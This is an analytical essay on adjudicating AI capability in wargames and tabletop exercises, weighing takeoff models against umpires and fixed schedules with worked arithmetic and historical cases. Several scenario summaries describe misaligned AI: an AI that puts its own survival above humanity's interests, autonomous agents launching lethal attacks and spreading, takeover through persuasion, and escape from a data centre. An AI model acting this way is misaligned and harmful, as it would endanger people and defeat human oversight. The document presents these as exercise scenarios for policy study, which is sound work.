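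The sum has compute doubling every six months during the pause, even though the company does no capability research. That may be right if the company has already ordered the chips and can use them to serve customers. But investors might hold back money from a company that has stopped improving its product, or the government team might block chip deliveries until research resumes. If compute stops growing during the pause, the company ends it with no more compute than it started with, and the takeoff ends at month 24.0, six months late. Gan stops compute growth when fitting the effect of safety research but lets it continue when simulating policies. The umpire has to choose one assumption, and the choice changes the delay by 1.6 months.

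Gan's model also doesn't include researchers, so if a team hires some of a rival's best people, the umpire has to guess how much extra compute they are worth.

### How one parameter changes the ruling

So far we have used Gan's assumed research elasticity of 0.5. If the designers had chosen 1, research would speed up in proportion to compute, and they would have to refit the model by lowering θ to about 0.0129 so that an undisturbed takeoff still lasts 18 months.

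Research capacity now doubles every six months, along with compute. The umpire measures research by the increase in 2^(*t*/6), which is 1 at month 0, 4 at month 12 and 8 at month 18. On this scale the whole takeoff takes 7 units of research, of which the company has done 3 by month 12, leaving 4.

- **Halving the research share** halves the pace, so the last 4 units take as long as 8 would have taken. 2^(*t*/6) has to reach 4 + 8 = 12.
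- **Pausing for six months** means starting from 8 and doing 4 more units at full speed. 2^(*t*/6) has to reach 8 + 4 = 12.

Both moves now end the takeoff at about month 21.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, pausing delayed the end by more than twice as much as halving did. The change in elasticity explains the difference, but players never see that number. They also couldn't tell which version of the model the umpire was using from its forecast without intervention, because both versions forecast an 18-month takeoff.

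With the higher elasticity, halving the compute cuts the pace by 50% instead of 29%. But the pause delays progress less, because the compute that builds up in the meantime doubles the pace instead of raising it by 41%.

The table shows when the takeoff ends for four values of the elasticity, with the model refitted to 18 months for each one. The value 0.3 comes from Forethought's main formula for software progress, and 0.9 is about the highest that METR's ranges imply.

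| Research elasticity | Halve the research share at month 12 | Pause from month 12 to month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Month 19.2 | Month 23.0 |
| 0.5 | Month 20.0 | Month 22.4 |
| 0.9 | Month 21.2 | Month 21.7 |
| 1.0 | Month 21.5 | Month 21.5 |

The exact tie in the last row is partly luck, because it occurs only for moves made at month 12. At month 9, the elasticity determines which move causes the longer delay. With an elasticity of 0.5, the takeoff ends at month 20.7 if the team halves the share and at month 21.8 if it pauses. With an elasticity of 1, it ends at month 22.3 after halving and at month 20.6 after pausing. A team that wanted as much safety work as possible for the least delay would therefore halve the share in the first case and pause in the second.

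The tie also applies only to the end date. With an elasticity of 1, the company that halved its research share is at 0.45 by month 18, while the company that paused is still at 0.21, so players would notice a difference during the game. But if the exercise is meant to teach how much a pause delays the most capable AI, they would come away with different lessons.

The example's elasticity of 1 is not extreme. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which puts the elasticity at or near 1. The paper makes this assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. That is a fair reason in a forecast, but in a game the assumption would determine how much a team loses by giving up compute.

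The umpire also can't look up the right value. How AI companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI is one of the biggest unknowns, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which asks the companies to publish those figures. It also points out that elasticities can change as a takeoff proceeds. If AI researchers become plentiful and chips don't, experiments may become the bottleneck, and research would then respond more strongly to compute at month 15 than at month 0. Gan's formula doesn't account for such changes because it uses one value throughout.

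Compute growth matters less for these two moves. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, while Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute, valued in dollars, has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. A dollar buys more computing power each year, so computing power grows faster than the dollar value and 2.2 is a low case. With 2.2-fold growth, an elasticity of 0.5 and another refit to 18 months, halving the research share ends the takeoff at month 20.2 and pausing ends it at month 23.0. Both results are within about half a month of the original ones, so an umpire with time to check only one parameter should check the elasticity.

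### From the index back to abilities

The umpire's result for month 15 puts the company's AI at 0.42. The players can't act on that number. The government team wants to know whether the AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and the company's security staff want to know whether it could break out of their data centre.

Gan defines the two ends of the index but nothing in between. At 0.42, the only ability we can get directly from the formula is the AI's research speed. With the same compute, the AI makes research go 2.7 times as fast as the Automated Coder did, compared with 3.1 times at full speed. The company team can use this to plan its next turn, but the government team learns very little from it.

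Everything else is up to the umpire. One umpire might reason that hacking is close to programming, so an AI well past the Automated Coder must already be better at it than any human. Another might expect real networks to be harder than the tests and withhold that ability until 0.7. Both would be using the model correctly, but their rulings could lead the government team to intervene in one game and not in the other.

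Designers can make these rulings more consistent by listing, before the game, what the AI can do in each month of an undisturbed takeoff. The umpire then converts 0.42 to month 14.2 and reads out the entry for month 14. This is quick and treats every team alike, but the designers have to decide for themselves when the AI learns to hack or persuade, because the formula doesn't cover that.

The list would also leave out how much AI the company can run. After a six-month pause, the company has the same AI as at month 12 but twice as many chips, so it can run about twice as many copies, yet *F* is 0.29 at both times. If the crisis is about what a large number of AI workers could do, the umpire has to account for the extra copies separately.

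Small differences can also disappear when an umpire describes the AI in words. The team that moved half of its research compute to safety is at 0.42 instead of 0.49, and the umpire may well give the same description for both. The team then sees no effect on capability that turn, despite its sacrifice. An umpire who wants players to notice the effect might also announce the delay of three and a half weeks, or hold back one ability that the AI would otherwise have had, though the formula doesn't determine which one.

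## The case for letting a model decide

The designers of an exercise can bind the umpire to whatever number the model produces. In the turn worked out above, the company would stand at 0.42 in month 15 even if everyone in the room found that implausible. People can favour such a rule without believing that 0.42 is correct, because they want a ruling that anyone can trace back to its assumptions and that would be the same for another team in the same position.

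### Assumptions on paper

Any ruling about AI capability contains assumptions. An umpire who says that a six-month pause set the company back four months has assumed something about how fast its compute grew in the meantime, but may not know what, and the players have no way to find out. Someone who builds a model has to make such assumptions explicit, because the formula can't be calculated until every parameter has a value.

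The AI Futures Project concedes that several important parameters in its forecasts are intuitive estimates, but thinks that a published model still makes its reasoning more transparent than a vague justification would. In its December 2025 revision, for example, the forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later than in the previous model, and the group could trace much of the change to one assumption, that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. An umpire whose opinion shifted that much between two games would probably rule differently in the second without anyone knowing why.

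Once an assumption is written as a number, other people can compare it with evidence. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) made such a comparison when they were looking for an existing wargame to adapt for *The First Battle of the Next War*, their study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game for training officers, the American F-35 and the Chinese J-20 each destroy the other on a roll of 7 or more on a 12-sided die, so every attack has a 50% chance of success. In most real conflicts, air forces have lost aircraft on fewer than 1% of sorties, and even in the Battle of Britain the rate was about 2%. The team decided to write its own rules rather than adapt an existing game.

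Two umpires with different hunches about dogfights would have little basis for settling their disagreement. Cancian and colleagues therefore prefer to base adjudication on quantitative models when a game is meant for analysis. They think the rules of teaching games don't have to match reality. By that standard, a binding model matters less in an AI exercise that gives officials practice in making hard decisions than in one whose organisers want to publish findings about takeoff.

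Explicit rules also limit what players can do. A game designer who joined a playtest of an AI game for about 40 people complained that nothing in it tracked resources. A team could declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, limited only by its imagination, its idea of its role and the game master's discretion. Players couldn't tell in advance how much the game master would let them do in a turn. The designer wanted the next version to track compute, talent, capital, infrastructure and chip fabrication.

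A takeoff model would partly address this complaint, since it would stop a company from using the same chips for both safety research and a training run. But the complaint only supports keeping track of resources, and a designer can do that by recording each team's chips on paper, without a model of how fast AI improves.

### One rule for every team

Suppose two companies have the same AI and the same compute, and both teams halve the share of compute they use for research in the same month. A model would delay both by the same amount. An umpire might be harder on the team that argued its case badly, or might forget the first ruling before making the second. Consistency matters even more when organisers run an exercise ten times with several umpires. If each umpire has their own view of takeoff speed, organisers can't tell whether the players or the umpires caused the sessions to end differently.

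One player who had taken part in two AI wargames wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies, and felt that the game master's limited time had reduced both games to quick ad hoc rulings. One game took an hour and a half and the other more than six hours, so a longer game evidently didn't solve the problem. Running a model during the game might solve it if the strategy came down to compute or staff. But creative strategies often don't. If a team corrupted its rival's experiments, for example, the game master would still have to make a quick ruling.

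A model also lets designers replay a turn with one choice changed. For example, they can restore the company's old research share, run the three months again and tell the team that it would have reached 0.49 instead of 0.42. An umpire can offer an opinion about what would have happened, but knowing how the game turned out may bias that opinion.

### RAND's automated wargames

The American military wanted this kind of replay for nuclear war, and RAND spent years trying to build it. *Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) traces the project to a 1978 complaint by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Strategists then had two separate tools. Games with human teams captured politics, surprise and the fear of escalation, but nobody could reproduce them systematically. Computer simulations were easy to rerun with different numbers, but they left out how people behave.

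Human teams were costly to reassemble, and having already played the game would bias their answers when an analyst asked what would have happened if they had made a different choice early on. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes human games as typically slow, undisciplined and unreproducible, and limited to a single scenario.

RAND's Strategy Assessment Center started work in April 1980. It automated the players as well as the adjudication. A simulation called Force Agent moved the military forces and calculated the results of combat. Red Agent played the Soviet Union, Blue Agent played the United States, and Scenario Agent played everyone else, deciding for instance whether a country would let a superpower use its bases. People could still take over any of these roles.

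Red and Blue consisted of rules arranged like a chain of command, with a national leadership at the top and commanders of particular theatres lower down. RAND even wrote a programming language that military experts could read, so that they could criticise and change the rules themselves. As Shukiar explains it, the national leadership reconsidered its plan in several steps:

1. The program saved the state of the war and ran it forward several days on the current plan.
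2. The leadership used this forecast to judge how the war was going, decided how far to escalate, and picked a new plan if the old one no longer fitted.
3. The program ran the war forward again on the new plan, then returned to the saved state.
4. The leadership compared the two forecasts and decided whether to switch.

Both forecasts relied on that side's beliefs about its enemy, which could be wrong, so the machine players could make the kinds of mistakes people make. Analysts could also swap in different versions of each leadership, which they called Ivans and Sams. One Sam might do anything to avoid nuclear war, while another took more risks. They could therefore rerun the whole war with a different Ivan and change nothing else, which no human game allows.

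Reproducibility was only part of the aim. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, wanted machine players whose reasons were explicit, so that others could debate and analyse them. Davis and Winnefeld thought writing the rules was valuable in itself, because it forced experts to state and explain their assumptions.

The project produced a working system. By 1985, according to Shukiar, the prototype was good enough for research, and analysts had used parts of it to study the defence of NATO. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, were finding it very challenging to decide how people and machines should share the work. By 1988, the US Naval Postgraduate School had a later version running on an ordinary workstation, which Channell (1988), in *Problems in Modeling Navies*, called impressive. Once someone had written the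 plans for both sides, a full global war took an hour or two to run, and an analyst could change almost any parameter.

Channell also found many faults in how the system modeled the war at sea. It gave both sides nearly perfect knowledge of where enemy ships were, largely ignored the weather, and treated the whole northeast Atlantic as a single area. Some units lacked weapons they carried in reality. Every rerun would have repeated these faults, but because the model was open to criticism, Channell could list them and recommend repairs, several of which RAND was already working on.

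His account also suggests that using a model doesn't get rid of judgment. If a result looked unrealistic, analysts could adjust the parameters until it matched the views of experienced naval officers. The officers' judgment then decides the outcome, though the changed parameters leave a record that someone can question later.

A bigger obstacle to copying RAND's approach in an AI exercise is that RAND replaced the people. That let it reproduce whole wars, but a tabletop exercise without people is just a simulation. A live takeoff model would replace only the Force Agent, so the Defense Science Board's complaint about human teams would still apply to the rest of the exercise.

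### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

The game that Cancian and colleagues eventually built is closer to what an AI exercise could do, because it kept the human players but used fixed rules to decide the results of combat. They ran it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Players commanded the forces on each side, and each turn covered three and a half days of war. Most games lasted about six turns, or three weeks, and a group could play one in a day.

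The team derived its rules from past military operations and weapons data. For a salvo of 25 supersonic missiles fired at a group of ships, it estimated that 15% would fail to launch or malfunction. The defenders would fire two interceptors at each remaining missile, each with a 70% chance of stopping it, for a combined 91%. Electronic warfare and other last-minute defences would stop 70% of the missiles that got past the interceptors, and 10% would miss anyway. The team then added a small chance of a disastrous mistake by either side and converted the results into a table for a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 6 no missiles hit, on 7 to 13 one hits, and on a 20 the whole group of ships is lost.

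When dice decide outcomes, the same move has the same odds each time but can produce different results. A takeoff model with fixed parameters uses no dice, so it would be more repeatable than the CSIS game.

The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions and played 24 games. Three games used the most likely value of every assumption, and 21 changed one or more. Even two possible values for each assumption would have given about 33.5 million combinations, so most of the 21 games changed several assumptions at once.

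The team paid special attention to whether JASSM-ER cruise missiles can hit moving ships, because the United States has thousands of them and the team wasn't sure they can. In the three games with the most likely assumptions, the missiles could hit moving ships. Two ended in a clear Chinese defeat and the third in a stalemate that was going against China. When the team changed only this assumption, it reported one clear Chinese defeat and two stalemates going against China.

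That is a difference of one game in three, and the original assumptions had already produced both kinds of ending, so judging by the scores alone, the missile might have made no difference. What happened during the games is better evidence. In every game with the most likely assumptions, the American side used up its stock of about 450 dedicated anti-ship missiles within a week, and the JASSM-ER then let it keep sinking ships from a safe distance. Without that option, American teams had to rely more on aircraft that fired from closer in, and lost more of them. Cancian and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause, and describe their games as a source of judgments about which assumptions matter.

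Repeated runs are more useful for telling consistent patterns from accidents. Bradley Martin, a RAND researcher who played in one of the games, told Breaking Defense (2022) that the outcome varied, but that both sides almost always took terrible losses. In another game, the Chinese team tried to guard its own coast while invading Taiwan and lost its entire invasion fleet in one turn. Anyone who had seen only that game would have badly misjudged China's chances. Most organisers of AI exercises can't assemble senior people 24 times, and an exercise run only once benefits much less from a reproducible ruling.

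Even a result that recurs in every game can come from the setup. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in each of the three games with the most likely assumptions, but the scenario had placed two carriers in exposed positions near Okinawa before the fighting began. If every session of an AI exercise ended with superintelligence in month eighteen, the organisers would need to check whether any choice by the players could have prevented it.

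The adjudication also left room for judgment and revision. Umpires had to rule on plausible moves that the rules didn't anticipate, and staff judged who was winning when a game stopped early. The rules changed a little during the project as expert players pointed out mistakes. Some models stayed private while awaiting a security review, so outsiders couldn't check everything.

### The same ruling in a different game

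Players make different choices even when a game's assumptions stay the same. In the three CSIS games with identical assumptions, the United States lost from 168 to 372 aircraft, and in one game the Chinese team never attacked the bases in Japan. Cancian and colleagues say it is impossible to hold players equal, because new players bring different ideas and returning players have learned from the last game.

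This limits what a replay can show in an AI exercise. If the designers undo the safety move and rerun one turn, the model produces a definite result for month 15. But by month 18, the rival company would have faced a stronger competitor for three months and might have cut its own safety work or asked the government for help. The model cannot predict which. A replay is therefore most informative about the turn in which the choice was made, and less informative about each turn after that.

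In *Thumb on the scale*, a 2026 paper about improving AI judges with methods from wargaming, every submission to the exercise came from a fixed script and an AI refereed. This makes it possible to compare judges on the same play, but it leaves out human participants. Designers of AI exercises could borrow the method for a rehearsal by writing down a dozen likely moves, giving the list to a takeoff model and several umpires, and seeing how much the umpires disagree. If the umpires nearly agree, consistency is a weak reason for using the model.

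A more serious objection is that a model can repeat an error exactly. Suppose the builder sets the research elasticity in Gan's model at 0.3 when the true value is 0.9. The model would then underestimate the delay from halving the research share at month 12 by about two months, and overestimate the delay from a six-month pause by more than a month. Every team in every session would learn the same wrong lesson. Ten umpires would make mistakes too, but probably different ones, and the designers could at least see from their disagreement that something was uncertain.

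Defenders of the model can reply that people can find a repeated error and correct it. They can then re-enter the moves from earlier session notes with the corrected value and see which rulings change, which nobody can do with an umpire's intuition.

Publishing a model lets readers find its errors, and the CSIS missile table is a small example. The table gives the chance of exactly two hits as 15%, but assigns that result to rolls of 14 to 17, which is four faces out of twenty, or 20%. The printed percentages therefore add up to only 95%. Readers can also see that the die faces cover every result, so the error would not have affected a group that rolled the die and read off the hits. The published account also counts the games with pessimistic assumptions as 19 in one place and 18 in another.

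Errors about the world are harder to catch. Before the AIM-9J air-to-air missile went to Vietnam, classified US Air Force tests projected that it would hit 92% of the time. Analysis after the war put the figure at 13%. Cancian and colleagues think secrecy made such mistakes possible by preventing the usual scrutiny, but it still took combat to reveal the true number. A wrong research elasticity is the same kind of error. People can question a published value, but to show that it is wrong they need data that AI companies mostly keep private.

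### Live use in AI exercises

No published AI exercise appears to have run a takeoff model live. One web search and one search of research preprints turned up none, though neither was exhaustive and organisers may well use such models without writing about them. Anyone who wants to make a model's result binding can't yet point to a published trial in an AI exercise.

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* added written rules for research and resources to the exercise, which *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes as a race to advanced AI among four or more governments or technology companies. The paper also examines how running the game has changed the facilitators' own views about the future of AI. That is reasonable to study, but it treats the umpires' judgment as a source of insight, whereas supporters of a binding model want to keep that judgment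 out of the ruling.

Other developers have automated adjudication with language models. *Rehearsing the Future* presents a prototype single-player exercise on AI risks, scored by a language model, and asks whether it is responsible to let AI do this. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* describes a more general system in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025). The system uses language models to play open-ended wargames. The models can act as allies or adversaries, invent new events in response to players' decisions and evaluate the outcome.

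A language model can respond to any move a player can put into words, including moves for which takeoff models have no input. But it lacks much of what attracts people who hold this view to takeoff models. It has no set value for research elasticity that someone could look up, or change before running the turn again. It may also give two teams different rulings because they worded the same move differently. It is closer to what the military handbooks call free adjudication, with a machine as the umpire.

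## The case for leaving capability to an umpire or a fixed schedule

Prussian officers were arguing about rules and umpires in the 1870s. Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's 1812 version of Kriegsspiel, their army's wargame, had rules for moving troops and resolving fights, and his son added dice and combat results tables in 1824. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) traces how a later generation came to see the tables as an obstacle and dropped them. People who would leave AI capability to an umpire, or to a schedule written before play, can make several of the same complaints about takeoff models.

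### What the Prussians dropped

Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who had fought in the war against France, published the most systematic list of complaints in 1873. He argued that working out losses from tables slowed the game without making the results much more realistic. The rules also kept the umpire, usually a senior officer, busy applying a procedure when he was supposed to be passing on his military judgment to the players.

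In one of Meckel's examples, three red platoons attack two blue ones across open ground. Even if red lost a third of its men on the way, under the tables the sides counted as equal in number and red had a good chance of winning. Meckel thought red's morale would suffer long before that. A takeoff model could go wrong in much the same way, because it includes the number of chips and perhaps staff but not whether a company's best researchers stop cooperating after a safety scandal.

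Meckel's own remedy kept the dice and tables, but after each round of combat the umpire would consider the state of the troops and choose which column of odds applied. Schuurman thinks this may well have made the game more realistic but almost certainly made it more cumbersome.

Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had run the General Staff's intelligence section during the same war, found a simpler answer in 1876 by dropping the dice, the tables and the detailed rules. He based his game on the staff ride, in which officers commanded imaginary troops across real countryside. The umpire decided the results as he saw fit, but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy kept the separate rooms, the written orders and the map, and his umpire still used a ruler to check how far troops could march.

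Verdy's club had been playing in a similar way for nearly twenty years, and Meckel had noticed that players elsewhere were bending the rules too. The free game also suited how the army trained its officers. Commanders were supposed to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how, so officers needed practice in judging situations for themselves. *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, a page from the US Naval Postgraduate School, adds that many players had begun to exploit the rules to win, until "tactical reality gave way to the rule book". Farrand Sayre, an American general, recommended the free game to Americans, arguing that the rigid game had tried the Germans' patience and that Americans were less patient.

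The free game needed very good umpires. Some writers of the time thought it suited the General Staff, while officers in ordinary regiments might be better served by the rigid version, and both kinds survived. The need for good umpires is where the precedent is weakest for AI. Meckel could tell that the tables were wrong because he had been to war. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so an umpire who finds a takeoff model's result implausible has no such experience to draw on.

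The US Army War College recently made a similar change in its teaching games. Three of its staff write in War Room, the college's online journal, that strict rules and laborious adjudication had produced mixed results in earlier games about China. A few seminars then tried *Pacific Strategy*, a three-day game about an invasion of Taiwan. Students brief the faculty on their plans, the faculty decide the outcome of any major battle, and a language model fills in details such as each unit's losses.

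The faculty who took part considered the game a success because students could concentrate on planning, but they don't report a comparison with seminars that kept the old rules. They also found that, even in a free game, players kept asking for figures that could be looked up, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours or how much ammunition there is on Guam. They recommend agreeing on such figures beforehand, partly so that competitive students can't claim the game was unfair.

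### How AI exercises settle capability

The AI Futures Project bases its exercise on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities rose at the scenario's pace.

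Before the AI did anything, Adler rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The dice therefore vary whether the company succeeded in giving its AI good values, while the schedule keeps the speed of progress fixed. The published scenario has two endings, and Adler describes the exercise as a way of exploring others. Organisers can see what people do at that speed with an AI they can trust or one they can't, and players don't have to spend time arguing about whether progress could be so fast.

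Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's. A live model wouldn't help with this. He could use it to determine whether the AI had become better than any human researcher, but he would still have to think of what such an AI would do.

Modelling influences this exercise before play begins, though less directly than players might suppose. *AI 2027* was written in parallel with its models over several months, and two of its writers later tried to reconstruct how much the models had influenced it. An early practice scenario, which they mostly scrapped, used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model. For the published scenario, takeoff modelling helped them choose the milestones and the progress multiplier at each one. They couldn't remember how much it had also changed how quickly one milestone followed another. They thought a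 crude early version might have changed this significantly, but they mostly used the takeoff model as a sanity check. The scenario did use their compute forecast directly.

The schedule is therefore expert judgment that its authors checked against a model. Supporters can reasonably say that the right time to use a model is while writing the scenario, because writers who get an odd result can spend a week finding out whether the model or their intuition is wrong, while an umpire in the middle of a game can't.

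RAND fixes capability more tightly in a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the US president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it. In the first turn, a cyberattack through vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, a week later, the advisers learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and have spread through digital systems worldwide, regardless of what the players recommended in the first turn.

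This gave the players less influence over events, but it let RAND put nearly the same problem to very different groups. One consisted mostly of analysts, and another entirely of current and former officials. In all four runs, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the responses they preferred were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan if China had done it, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if an AI had. They also looked for measures that would make sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure.

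A takeoff model would have added little here. Under most assumptions, AI capability doesn't change much in a week, and the players struggled because they didn't know whom they were fighting. A fixed schedule fits best when a game covers so little time that capability barely needs recomputing.

A computed capability level could have spoiled another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, because the players had to judge for themselves whether claims about AGI were true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. It begins with intelligence that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI.

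If the umpire had announced that the company's AI was at 0.42 on the way to superintelligence, the players would have known something that no official in their position could know, and they would have had no reason to discuss the company's claim. This is a better objection to false precision than the possibility that 0.42 is wrong, because it applies even if the figure is exactly right. An umpire could keep the figure secret and give players only vague intelligence reports based on it, but a designer who wants to study how officials handle vague reports can write them without a model.

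Organisers can also use a fixed scenario to ensure that a particular problem comes up. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public funding, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safety constraints and that anyone can download, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

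All three groups had to deal with the second AI model because the organisers had decided it would appear. If a quantitative model run during play had governed its development, one group might have delayed it by restricting chips, and the organisers would have learned less about how governments respond to an AI that anyone can download. The officials also found they had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer told them.

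### Intelligence Rising and its technology tree

*Intelligence Rising* gives players more control over AI progress. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) say in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that results in the early, free version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or beliefs about how AI and politics work. They then introduced a technology tree, a chart of which technologies a team must develop before attempting others. Each turn, teams assigned units of AI "talent" to technologies or products and rolled one die per unit to see whether they succeeded.

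The facilitators describe a later version in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. The tree has two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. Teams can do research in secret, and some projects increase a team's capacity for further research. Each team can also invent and take two policy actions per turn, and the facilitator decides the results on the spot.

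The technology tree is much simpler than a takeoff model. It fixes the order in which technologies arrive but lets teams influence the timing, while the facilitator rules on actions such as nationalising a company. At the end, a dice roll usually decides whether the most advanced AI is safe.

The facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, enough to look for patterns in how teams compete. When all research was public, technology companies almost always raced each other. Teams often stole secrets, and in several games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together, and the facilitator then asked each one in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one defected. A fixed schedule would have made such defection hard to study, because a team gains nothing by cheating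 if its research can't change when the AI arrives.

Some of the patterns come partly from the game's design. The facilitators say they built it so that companies race ahead and cause problems for governments unless the governments act early. They then saw governments fall behind in most games. This result is useful for teaching because it shows how seldom players avoided the outcome the designers had made likely, but it is weak evidence about what real governments would do.

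### Moves that no model foresaw

Players also do things that takeoff models have no input for. One player wrote up an AI Futures Project game in which China's leaders were competent and considered both AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable. In the player's view, an AI could effectively take over the world by persuasion early in the game, once everyone important was relying on AI advisers. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. Copies of the AI with different instructions came into conflict.

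A research elasticity doesn't help an umpire decide who wins a struggle over standing instructions. The umpire could rule on such moves and run a takeoff model for everything else, but the software may still affect which moves players try. CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication*, written about military games, warns that computerised events tend to become more rigid overall because the system needs data prepared in advance. Players who see an umpire typing in compute shares may start to think mainly in those terms. Nobody seems to have tested this in an AI exercise.

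The same game also produced the situation hardest for a fixed schedule to handle. The game opened about nine months before superintelligence, and at one point conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. The player explains that this made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the world's compute. The player doesn't say whether or how the facilitator changed the pace of AI progress.

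Gan's model gives a rough idea of what was at stake. Take the company from the worked example, which would complete its takeoff at month 18, and suppose that a strike at month 12 destroys three quarters of its compute. The research elasticity is 0.5, and the company keeps using half of its remaining compute for capability research. The result depends on what happens to its supply of new chips:

| After the strike | Takeoff ends |
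|---|---|
| New chips keep arriving in the quantities planned before the strike | Month 19.9 |
| Compute doubles every six months from its new, lower level | Month 22.4 |
| No new chips arrive | Month 26.3 |

The first row may seem surprisingly early. Without the strike, the chips due the following month would have increased the company's compute by 12%. The same delivery now increases it by 49%, so the company is back to its old level in less than five months. This effect made Taiwan matter more in the game.

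A fixed schedule would end the takeoff at month 18 in all three cases. Players who had risked a world war to slow AI down would find they had achieved nothing, and they would be right to object. This is a strong argument against following a schedule exactly in a game that covers months and allows attacks on data centres.

It is a weaker argument for making a model binding, because someone would first have to decide which row applies. That depends on whether the factories in Taiwan are still working and whether ships can leave port. The umpire would also have to decide whether copies of the AI survived elsewhere and whether the company would take chips away from its customers. A military expert in the room may know more about the ports than the person running the model. Once someone has settled these questions, the arithmetic is still worth doing, because few people would guess that losing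 three quarters of the compute could cause a delay of less than two months.

The umpire can avoid the worst result by treating the schedule as a default and moving its later entries back by a few months. The AI Futures Project's facilitators must sometimes do something like this already. The same player reports that in an earlier game they played, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily because the pause succeeded. They couldn't have won that way if the AI had kept improving on schedule.

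In *Intelligence Rising*, facilitators have ruled on similar events. When China blockaded Taiwan or otherwise cut off its chip exports, research slowed for the American teams. Wars reduced data centre capacity, AI talent and safety research, and gave teams a reason to rush. The facilitators report that Taiwan often comes up in their games but doesn't determine the outcome. However, they decided how much a blockade slowed research. If they had ruled that it stopped research for a year, Taiwan might often have determined the outcome.

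### The umpire as a dominant player

Downes-Martin objected to this kind of result in a 2011 conference paper, two years before the published article. In a game about a small battle, the umpire rolls dice to choose among outcomes consistent with physics and past battles, or picks one that suits the purpose of the game. On a novel problem such as a takeoff, the umpire first has to decide what the possible outcomes are.

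The umpires make up the rules of the world as they go and decide what each team gets to know. Downes-Martin thinks this makes them the most powerful players in the game, although they understand the problem no better than anyone else. He argues that expert advisers don't solve this, because if they know more than the players, the organisers should explain why they aren't playing. He also cites research suggesting that older and more experienced people, whom organisers like to invite, tend to be overconfident about events they can't control. He says the results are compelling but unreliable.

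Advocates of a binding model might welcome this objection, but it also applies to them, because someone who guesses a research elasticity is deciding how the world works without having seen a takeoff. Downes-Martin argues that it makes little sense to adjudicate from statistics when there are too few past cases to produce them, even where quantitative theories exist. He concludes that novel problems call for umpires who choose the outcome.

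Downes-Martin's own remedy is to keep the umpires in charge and study them as players. Analysts would record the umpires' moves and beliefs along with the other players'. They would also focus less on what players decided than on why, because he thinks people can't predict what they would do in a different situation, while their beliefs are more stable. The US Naval War College used part of this approach in a 2009 nuclear game, where analysts compared the message each side meant to send with the one its opponent received. They didn't analyse the umpires as players, though Downes-Martin says the design could easily have included this.

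In an AI exercise, a notetaker could ask the umpire for a reason after each capability ruling. An answer such as "I assumed the Taiwanese factories were still running" takes a few seconds to write down and gives analysts most of what they need to know about the missile case. A fixed schedule also helps, because it records the designers' beliefs about how fast AI capability would grow before anyone plays.

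The designers of *Intelligence Rising* use the discussion after the game for a similar purpose. They reveal whatever the facilitator kept hidden and ask players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Verdy's umpires explained their decisions afterwards for much the same reason.

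This works only if some of the players disagree with the umpire. The organisers of *Intelligence Rising* found groups largely by word of mouth, often among people already interested in AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Such players can catch technical mistakes, but they may share the facilitator's assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The facilitators acknowledge in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that they also designed the game, and so pushed its stories in particular directions. They filled in their documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, which would make it hard to study their rulings afterwards, as Downes-Martin recommends.

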